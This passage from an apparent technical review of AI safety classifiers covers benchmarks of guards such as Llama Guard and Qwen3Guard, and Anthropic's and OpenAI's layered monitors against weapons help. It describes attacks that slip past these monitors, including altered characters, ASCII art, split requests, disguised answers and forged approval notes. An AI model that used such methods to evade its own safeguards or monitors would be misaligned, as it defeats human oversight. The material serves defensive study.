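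Young suggests that the developers may have trained their guards on the public test prompts or very similar ones, but acknowledges that the experiment cannot prove this. No developer could have trained on the new prompts, but Young also deliberately made them less explicit than the public ones. To separate the two effects, a test would need new prompts as explicit as the public ones.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, both specialised guards and general-purpose models instructed to classify messages. None of the researchers sells guards. Their main set has 1,100 plainly harmful prompts. About 420 came from published data sets, and the researchers wrote the rest or generated them with a language model and paraphrased them. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts in strict mode and blocked none of the 300 harmless ones. Even if it caught every published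 prompt, it must have caught at least 91% of the new ones.

So Qwen3Guard does not fail on prompts just because they are new, and the professional framing probably explains more of the drop than training on test material does. Some of the drop may also come from disagreement about policy. One of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many providers would want their model to answer.

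Two guards also sometimes wrote an ordinary answer instead of a verdict, a failure that accuracy does not show. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained the harmful material that the guard should have flagged. Young attributes the failure to the guards' origins as chat models. A provider can limit the damage by never showing a guard's output to users and by blocking any message for which the guard returns no clear verdict.

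### Altered text

A misspelling that people can easily read can still greatly change a classifier's input, because language models process tokens instead of letters. In a harmless example from *LiteToken* (2026), the word "assembly" can be a single token, but adding a third "s" splits it into two, including the rare fragment "sembly". A classifier that learned to associate a whole word with harm may have had few training examples containing the word's fragments.

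*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that changing one character altered the token sequence four to ten times as much as deleting a word. It then compared four models trained with the same recipe to judge how similar sentences are. At a noise level of 10%, the model that reads individual characters kept 70% of its performance when characters were altered, while the three that read larger tokens kept 49% to 55%. All four kept 85% to 90% when words were deleted instead. These models are not moderation classifiers, but the comparison is good evidence that tokenisation itself causes much of the weakness to altered characters.

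Chat models also use tokens, but they can often recover the meaning of text split in unusual ways. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) finds that language models can handle such text, though they generally do worse as the pieces get smaller. A small guard model with a different tokeniser may miss the meaning of text that the chat model can still interpret. Sharing a tokeniser would give both models the same pieces, although the larger one might still interpret them better.

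Developers can also train a guard on text split in varied ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) proposes this so that a model does not depend on one way of splitting text. The choice of tokeniser also matters, but its effects are harder to predict. In *TokSuite* (2025), the tokeniser that best withstood changes to multilingual text had a vocabulary built only from English, about an eighth the size of some multilingual ones.

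*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised commercial detectors with general-purpose models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful. Some of the detectors recognised well-known jailbreaks but caught almost no requests written in a standard computer encoding. Two of them also missed nearly all direct harmful questions, though this is less serious than it sounds because their developers built them to detect jailbreaks, not harmful subjects. The researchers concluded that detecting misuse requires general ability.

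The 2026 study by Waibl and colleagues revises that conclusion. It found that specialised guards matched the best general-purpose models on plainly worded requests, but the general-purpose models still did better overall on jailbreaks. The specialised jailbreak detectors wrongly flagged a median of 50.4% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, against 14.2% for general-purpose models. One detector caught 95.3% of attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests, so it was mostly detecting the style.

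ASCII art, which draws letters out of keyboard characters, was the hardest disguise to detect. The median system caught 11.6% of these prompts. Only two of 19 caught more than half, and those two also flagged most harmless prompts in the same form. General-purpose models did worse than specialised detectors, with a median of 10.1% against 43.1%. Waibl and colleagues did not test whether a chat model would answer the prompts, and a missed prompt does little harm if the chat model cannot read it either.

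### The gap between the guard and the chat model

The dangerous inputs are those that the chat model can interpret but the moderation classifier cannot. The gap in capability tends to grow when a provider improves its chat model but keeps the same small classifier. Theorists have proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that a filter with much less computing power than the model it protects can be evaded.

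The most obvious gap is in languages other than English. On the multilingual test mentioned earlier, WildGuard's score across many languages was less than half its score in English. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark of safety policies for African languages, every family of guards scored highest in English. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 score of 97.3 in English, which a provider could easily mistake for its performance in other languages.

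Collecting labelled examples in every language would be expensive. *CREST* (2025) describes a cheaper approach, which sorts 100 languages into groups and trains a classifier on translated examples in 13 widely used languages. Applying that training to related languages works only to the extent that the model's existing knowledge connects them, and a literal translation may miss local slang or references.

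A weak guard does not necessarily make a language dangerous. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested commercial chat models' refusals in ten languages and found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. The models' responses were also less certain in those languages. An attacker gains most from a language that the chat model handles well but the guard handles poorly, and neither kind of test measures that combination directly.

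Classifiers can also miss harmful content in long prompts. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested guards on long jailbreak prompts, partly because many guards accept only about 4,096 tokens. Llama Guard's F1 score was 0.49 on these prompts, compared with 0.90 on one of the other attack sets. But GPT-4o, which accepts much longer text, scored only 0.46 when given a short instruction to act as a guard. A larger limit isn't enough, because the guard must also find the relevant passage. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose own guard scored a perfect 1.00 on the long prompts, so an independent test would be more convincing.

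A provider could remove the gap in understanding by using the chat model as its own guard. Mariaccia and colleagues found that this has some potential, because models often answered prompts that they classified as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such prompts, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A separate check by the same model could have stopped those answers, but the provider would have to run a large model twice.

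When a general-purpose model checks prompts for harm, its accuracy depends on the instruction it receives as well as its ability. In Waibl and colleagues' main test, which gave every such model the same one-line instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 74.0% of the plainly harmful prompts. In a separate trial, a longer instruction raised its accuracy by ten points but lowered GPT-5.2's, so a provider has to tune the instruction for each model.

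### Meaning that depends on context

Suppose an assistant with access to a bank account is about to transfer $500. The payment is legitimate if the user asked for it, but it is theft if the assistant found the instruction in a stranger's email. A guard that reads only the proposed payment receives the same text in both cases, so it blocks both with the same probability p. Its miss rate is 1 − p and its false-alarm rate is p, so the two rates add up to 1 however capable the guard is.

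Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, built 123 pairs of this kind from AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. The action and the instruction were identical within each pair. Only the source of the instruction differed, which was either the trusted user or untrusted tool output. Ray told three language models the source and measured how often they gave the unauthorised action a higher risk score:

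concordance = (wins + ties/2) / pairs.

A model that ignores the source scores 0.5. The seven-billion-parameter model had 116 wins, six ties and one loss, for a score of 0.97. The three-billion-parameter model had 15 wins and 108 ties, for a score of 0.56, and the smallest model tied on every pair. Context therefore helps only if the guard is capable enough to use it. An exchange classifier includes the prompt behind an answer, which is important context, but the prompt would not show where an assistant found an instruction.

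Extra text can also mislead a guard. Many commercial assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of five guards on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five Wikipedia passages added to each question. The passages were harmless, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

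On average, 10.9% of the verdicts on questions changed, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24% of the questions. Roughly 22% of all the questions went from caught to missed, and only 2% went from missed to caught. When the guards judged answers, 8.4% of the verdicts changed. A manual check of 150 of these changes found that 64% were for the worse.

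Adding one passage was enough to cause most of the changes in the guards' verdicts, so length alone doesn't explain the problem. For most guards, relevant passages affected verdicts on answers slightly more than random ones did. Giving the guards more time to reason and warning them about the added documents helped only a little. A provider can avoid the problem by showing the guard the user's question without the documents, but the guard will then miss any instructions that someone has planted in the documents.

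An attacker may also write some of the context. Ray took 35 planted instructions and added to each a 16-token statement that an administrator had already approved the action. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 models that Ray tested as guards. The nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, were inconclusive. A guard should therefore get information about permissions from the provider's software, not from text that an outsider can edit.

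There is less evidence on requests that each look harmless but together form a harmful project. Neither Young nor Waibl and colleagues tested attacks over several turns, so their results cannot show how often guards miss such attacks.

### Harms outside the category list

A classifier can interpret a message correctly and still allow it because its policy does not cover the harm involved. Ray ran Llama Guard 3 on 60 examples of tool use, including destructive actions and breaches of privacy rules. It caught 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted actions. On AgentDojo, it caught 54% of the planted instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of ordinary user tasks. The false-alarm rates are nearly equal, so a stricter threshold on one set does not explain the difference in detection.

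Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content only partly carry over to rules about what an assistant may do. None of Llama Guard 3's categories covers obeying an instruction from the wrong person. Missing context may also have contributed, because the test gave the guard each instruction without the document that contained it. The test used only 35 planted instructions, so the 54% figure has a margin of error of about 16 points.

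Detectors built specifically to catch prompt injections do better than general-purpose models. In Waibl and colleagues' tests, one such detector, PIGuard, caught 92.1% of injections and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. But the researchers asked those models whether the text was harmful, not whether it tried to redirect an assistant, so a more suitable question might narrow the difference.

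The same study found 30 blind spots, which it defined as categories in which a system's detection rate was at least 20 percentage points below its overall rate. OpenAI's moderation service caught 74.1% of all harmful prompts but only 38.0% of those about scams and manipulation and 46.2% of those about privacy. Llama Guard 4 flagged 82.3% of all harmful answers but only 43.0% of those about plagiarism, fake credentials and spam. Llama Guard 4's standard list of categories doesn't include academic dishonesty, so some of those misses reflect Meta's choice of policy rather than a failure to apply it.

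A classifier can have a category for a type of harmful content and still miss much of that content. Llama Guard 4 has a hate category but caught only 42.2% of the hateful prompts. Each category in the test had about 100 examples, which gives a margin of error of roughly nine points, too small to explain so many misses. A provider therefore needs to test each category that matters to it, including those listed in the classifier's documentation.

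### Detection, false alarms and delay

Kumar and colleagues propose a "no free lunch" hypothesis that no guard can minimise misses, false alarms and loss of usefulness at once. They compared commercial services, small classifiers and general-purpose models on five sets of attacks and five sets of mostly ordinary prompts. The table gives F1 scores for WildJailbreak, one of the attack sets, and PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It also gives the average delay on the attack sets.

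| Guard | WildJailbreak | PHTest | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Llama Guard | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o, short instruction | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, detailed instruction | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short instruction | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
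| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with reasoning | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.90 | 0.86 | 8.59 |

Azure's perfect score on harmless prompts means little because it also let most attacks through. Asking Gemini to reason improved its detection of attacks but made it over four times slower and much more likely to flag harmless prompts. This comparison shows the trade-off most clearly because only the instruction changed. If every PHTest prompt counts as harmless, Gemini's false-alarm rate rose from about 7% without reasoning to about 30% with it.

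These results support a weaker claim than the hypothesis. Adjusting one guard usually means giving something up, but a different guard may be better in every respect. GPT-4o with the short instruction beat OpenAI's moderation service on both sets, although it was slower. A more detailed instruction improved GPT-4o's detection considerably with few additional false alarms. Enkrypt AI's guard was the fastest in the table and one of the better detectors. That is evidence against a strict trade-off, but it comes from the company's own test.

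### Adversarial training and larger guards

Developers can recover some of the losses by attacking a classifier and training it on the attacks that succeed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested this on classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and choosing the less harmful of two answers. The attack added ten tokens to the end of a message, using the classifier's internal calculations to choose tokens that would change its verdict. In each round, the researchers added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and the ordinary data.

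After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5%, and accuracy on ordinary messages usually stayed the same or improved. The protection also carried over to a weaker kind of attack. But even in the largest models, it largely failed when the added tokens came at the beginning of the message instead of the end, so training against known attacks can leave a guard exposed to a fairly simple variation.

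Without adversarial training, larger classifiers resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others, and on spam one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level of protection, but more computation in total. At any given size, an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's computation by less than doubling their own. This advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage. Their strongest attack needs access to the classifier's weights, which outsiders do not have for a hosted guard.

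In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), larger chat models took up to 20 times as much computation to break as smaller ones, but attacks eventually succeeded about as often against both.

Larger versions of guards already on the market have brought modest or mixed gains. In Waibl and colleagues' test, the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the plainly harmful prompts, compared with 92.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version, and cost about five times as much to run in batches. Young found that the smallest Llama Guard 3 was more accurate overall than the eight-billion-parameter version, but it allowed only 64% of harmless prompts, compared with 97% for the larger one.

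Waibl and colleagues also compared six pairs of general-purpose models on jailbreaks, each pairing an older or smaller model with a newer or larger one from the same family. The newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms in five pairs, but in three of those it also caught fewer attacks. In the sixth pair, gpt-oss, the 120-billion-parameter version caught 88.2% of attacks, compared with 67.3% for the 20-billion-parameter one, but it raised more false alarms and took about two and a half seconds per prompt.

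## Classifiers built to block help with weapons

Guards such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard try to catch many kinds of harm. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the narrower job of blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic designed it mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. They reason that someone without scientific training would need correct, detailed answers to most of the questions that come up in making a weapon, and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on a single question would therefore help that person much less than one that works on nearly all of them.

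### From written rules to training data

The process starts with a constitution, a written list of content the classifiers should allow or block. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals. It forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and with scaling up their production. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the method, gives the simpler example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Spelling out the allowed content helps limit false positives.

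A model trained only to be helpful writes prompts that cover all the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers then vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks, including long prompts and conversations over several turns. The training set also includes harmless queries collected from contractors. Anthropic can change what the classifiers block by editing the constitution and generating new examples.

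Anthropic trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier processes the prompt and outputs its verdict as the next token, much like Llama Guard. Anthropic also trained it to block prompts that tell the model to encode its answer, because the output classifier doesn't receive the prompt and might fail to interpret an encoded answer.

The output classifier reads the answer as the chat model writes it and can stop it at any token. It is a language model with an extra layer that produces a score at each token. Training minimises

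loss = λ L_text + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t).

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not, and p_t is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Adding it with weight λ discourages overfitting.

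Once the system has stopped an answer, it does not start again, so the highest score so far decides the outcome. The researchers built this into training by gradually replacing the current score s_t with the running maximum:

p_t = (1 − ω) s_t + ω max(s_1, …, s_t).

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and ω is 0.5, the third prediction is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.45. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because the classifier would learn only from the highest-scoring token in each answer.

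### The prototype and its bounty

Anthropic first built a prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model. It invited 405 people to attack the system through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 actively took part. They had ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all of them. A language model graded the answers using a list of key points, and an answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answers of a model without safeguards.

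The participants submitted 113 reports over an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of the reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

Sharma and colleagues use the best participant's result to illustrate why partial success matters less in a long project. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and a partial answer is useless. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through ten of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a partial answer may be enough for some.

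The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which made it far too strict to sell and makes its resistance to jailbreaks less impressive. Some of the most successful reports also came from testers who exploited the grader, either by rewording a question until it was nearly innocuous or by getting an answer so long that it happened to contain many of the key points. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

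The researchers used a sample of the participants' prompts to measure how much each safeguard contributed. The model trained only for helpfulness gave a disallowed answer to about 16% of the prompts, and the model with refusal training to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction on these prompts therefore came from the classifiers. The starting rate was low, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the safeguards.

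### A version for ordinary use

To build a more practical system, the researchers trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and expanded the list of allowed content. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives below fixed limits. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of ordinary multi-turn conversations.

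This version guarded a later Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The automated test used 5,681 attacks built from techniques that the researchers had kept out of the classifiers' training data. They had also removed attacks that failed even against a model without refusal training. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and with them in place no single technique obtained answers to all ten target questions. The set of attacks was fixed, so nobody was adjusting them in response to each block.

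The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The increase was not statistically significant. It was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so an average over all traffic understates the effect on chemists. Similarly, biologists later bore most of the burden of Claude Fable 5's strict launch settings. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to serve the model.

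### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of this system. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Of the 13,960 people who tried it, 339 passed at least one level, and those 339 spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal. It judged another to be borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the prompt for some other questions. The other two did not meet its definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

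Some of the most successful methods disguised the answer so that the output classifier did not detect it. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack because an automated grader gave participants immediate feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live product it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found. The grader was imperfect and refused to judge about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes.

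Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the prototype in a similar number of hours, but it refused far more harmless traffic. The challenge shows that a determined attacker could take less than a week to break a version that stopped most attacks while remaining lenient enough for ordinary use.

### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the second generation, which Anthropic designed to address two weaknesses of the first. A reconstruction attack splits a forbidden request into pieces that look harmless separately and has the chat model put them together from the prompt. An output obfuscation attack gets the chat model to disguise its answer so that it looks harmless without the prompt. Both kinds of attack tend to make the model's answers less accurate, though some attacks reduce accuracy much less than others.

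The first generation was vulnerable to these attacks because it checked the prompt and the answer separately. The input classifier could miss a request that was split into pieces and reassembled only in the model's answer, and the output classifier did not have the prompt needed to interpret a disguised answer. Anthropic replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the whole exchange again as each batch of new tokens arrives. It can reuse its earlier computation on the prompt, so the repeated checks take less computation.

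The researchers needed no special training method for this. They gave the whole exchange to an input classifier built from Claude 3.5 Haiku. This classifier cost 50% more to run than their rebuilt version of the first-generation system, whose output classifier was a smaller model.

Anthropic tested the two systems with another bounty, using eight CBRN questions. It defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that obtained answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first-generation system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 attacks obtained answers to all eight questions, and participants said these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

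### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, Anthropic used two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small model screens all traffic, and a larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, checks only the exchanges the first one flags. A false positive at the first stage uses some extra computation but does not by itself cause a refusal, so the small model's threshold for flagging can be low.

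The small model uses about a third as much computation as the large one and passes about 10% of exchanges on to it. If the small model uses one unit of computation per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with three for running the large model on everything. Altogether, the new system used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, although much of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software.

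Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, nearly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. The first stage, which processes everything, now accounted for about 77% of the total compute (1/1.3), so further savings had to come mainly from that stage.

### Linear probes

The chat model has already processed the whole exchange by the time it writes the next token, and a linear probe can reuse that work. At token t, it computes

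p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b).

Here ψ_t is the list of the chat model's activations at that token, taken from all its layers. W is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and b. This total is the logit, z_t, which the function σ turns into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a higher logit means harm is more likely.

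A probe requires very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that judges every token separately can raise a false alarm over one odd word. The researchers therefore average the logits over the last M tokens:

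z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M.

They found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose one token in a harmless passage has a logit of 6 and the other 15 have logits of −3. That token alone would get a probability of 0.998, but the average logit is (6 − 45)/16, or about −2.4, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.08. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

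Training raises another problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences that could just as well begin a harmless one. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest:

loss = Σ_t w_t BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_k e^(z̄_k/τ).

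The weights add up to 1, and the constant τ controls how strongly they favour high scores. The researchers set it to 1.

For example, a harmful exchange might have three scored positions, with average logits of −4, −4 and 3. The first two come before anything harmful appears. Each has a loss of 4.02, because the probe gives it a low probability of harm while the label is "harmful". The third has a loss of only 0.05. With a plain average, the loss would be 2.70, and training would push the probe to raise its scores for the harmless opening. With the weighted average, the third position gets 99.8% of the weight and the loss is about 0.06, so the probe can correctly treat the opening as harmless.

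If the whole exchange were harmless, the third position would be a false alarm with a loss of 3.05 and would receive almost all the weight. This matches how the system works in use, where one confident alarm is enough to stop the answer.

### How well the probes worked

The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worse without the averaging, without the weighted loss, or with fewer layers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

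Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* suggests that attackers can manipulate the model's final output more easily than its activations. The paper's evidence for this is indirect. The probe's scores on jailbreaks correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe seems to use different information. The researchers chose the best mixture of scores on the same data they used to report the result, which slightly inflates it, although an equal mixture did almost as well.

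This test cut every conversation off at 20,000 tokens, which can hide failures on longer inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probes for detecting help with cyberattacks generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones. New probe designs fixed this, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle multi-turn conversations and red-teamers who adapted their attacks. Like Anthropic, Google got the best accuracy for the computing power used by pairing probes with a language model used as a classifier. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini.

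### One exchange through the final system

In Anthropic's final system, a probe reads every exchange as the model writes. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

Suppose the probe sends any exchange with a logit above −1 to the second classifier, and the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 1. (These thresholds and the scores that follow are invented.) A user sends a forbidden chemistry request in harmless-looking pieces. The probe gives the prompt a score of −4, so the second classifier does not run and the chat model starts to answer. As the model puts the pieces together, the probe's averaged score rises to 1.6, so the second classifier runs on the prompt and the answer so far and gives them a score of 2.0. The final score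 is 0.55 × 1.6 + 0.45 × 2.0, or 1.78, so the system stops the answer.

A student's question about an industrial process might also get 1.6 from the probe. If the classifier recognises it as ordinary coursework and gives it −3.0, the final score is −0.47 and the answer continues. The classifier can correct the probe's false alarms this way, but not its misses. If a harmful request were disguised well enough to get −1.5 from the probe, the classifier would never run on the exchange.

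Anthropic ran the system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to the next stage, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic estimated that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

### Testing the comparison

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems by cost, refusals and the rate at which red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities. The table adds the number of vulnerabilities found in each system and a 95% confidence interval for each rate, calculated by assuming that discoveries are independent random events.

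| System | Cost relative to first generation | Vulnerabilities found | Rate per thousand queries (95% interval) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
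| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is large and easy to measure, but the improvement in security is much less certain because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. They found 73% fewer per query in the final system than in the first generation, but the intervals for the two rates overlap for most of their length. Of the 14 vulnerabilities found across both systems, one was in the final system, which received 22% of the queries. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the final system would have had one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time by chance.

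The evidence is better for judging the whole exchange, as all three later systems do. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first generation. If the underlying rate had not changed, a result at least this favourable would occur 4% to 5% of the time.

Even these calculations understate the uncertainty, because one red-teamer may send thousands of related queries, which are not really independent. The conditions also changed between rounds. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before testing the cascade, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the rewards for universal attacks. The systems guarded different chat models, too. Some of these changes probably helped the attackers, so the later systems may be better than their rates suggest.

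Anthropic describes the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But the rebuilt first-generation system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system also refused more traffic than either the exchange classifier or the cascade did. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the figure in the paper includes all refused queries. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate could be lower than 0.05%.

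A bounty can also miss attacks that more skilled people would find. No participant found a jailbreak that made the cascade answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Since experts broke the cascade when bounty participants could not, this result shows that such attacks are hard for bounty participants to find, but not that none exist.

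### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI introduced its own cascade in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use tools. It was the company's first release with the safeguards it reserves for high biological and chemical risk. Like the later monitor on GPT-6 Astra, the agent's monitor runs a fast topic classifier and then a reasoning model, but it covers only biology. The reasoning model distinguishes help with weapons from high-risk dual-use work, such as modifying a virus, and from general scientific explanations. The monitor checks users' messages, the agent's use of external tools and its final answers.

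OpenAI set the first tier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. On data resembling real traffic, the first tier caught 96.0%, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the disallowed content in its own test, and 64.7% of what it flagged was disallowed. That test consisted of difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the reasoning model should do better on ordinary traffic. Because the two tiers were tested on different kinds of data, multiplying their detection rates would not give the rate for the whole system.

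OpenAI's design differs from Anthropic's mainly in its first stage. OpenAI's filter flags requests by subject, so it sends a student's biology homework to the second stage along with a request for a weapon. This puts more harmless material through the compute-heavy second stage, but an attacker can't avoid that stage by making a biology question look innocent. They would have to hide that it is about biology. Anthropic's probe detects harm and can leave most ordinary science unflagged, but a request with a convincing innocent purpose might score low enough to avoid the second stage. The companies tested their systems on different data, so their figures can't show which design works better.

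OpenAI used the same monitor for GPT-5 in August 2025, and outside testing showed that it could block jailbreaks that got past refusal training. Participants in a contest run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get the model to help with biological weapons and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58; the other two were grading errors.

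The UK AI Security Institute had more information than an ordinary attacker, including the monitor's design, the content policy and the monitor models' reasoning. It found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's refusals without making it less capable. The monitor caught the resulting content in all but one case, where the attack got past every layer. OpenAI was patching that weakness when it published the results, and said developing the attack on a live account would have triggered many flags and eventually a ban. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested ChatGPT agent, warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, which could become a single point of failure.

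OpenAI has since added the kind of signal Anthropic gets from its probes. The activation classifiers that can interrupt GPT-6 Astra's answers were first added in 2026 to the GPT-5.6 models Sol and Terra. In Astra, they also help sort conversations by topic, alongside an updated version of the older topic classifier. A flag from either is enough to send content to the second tier. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune these classifiers for each one.

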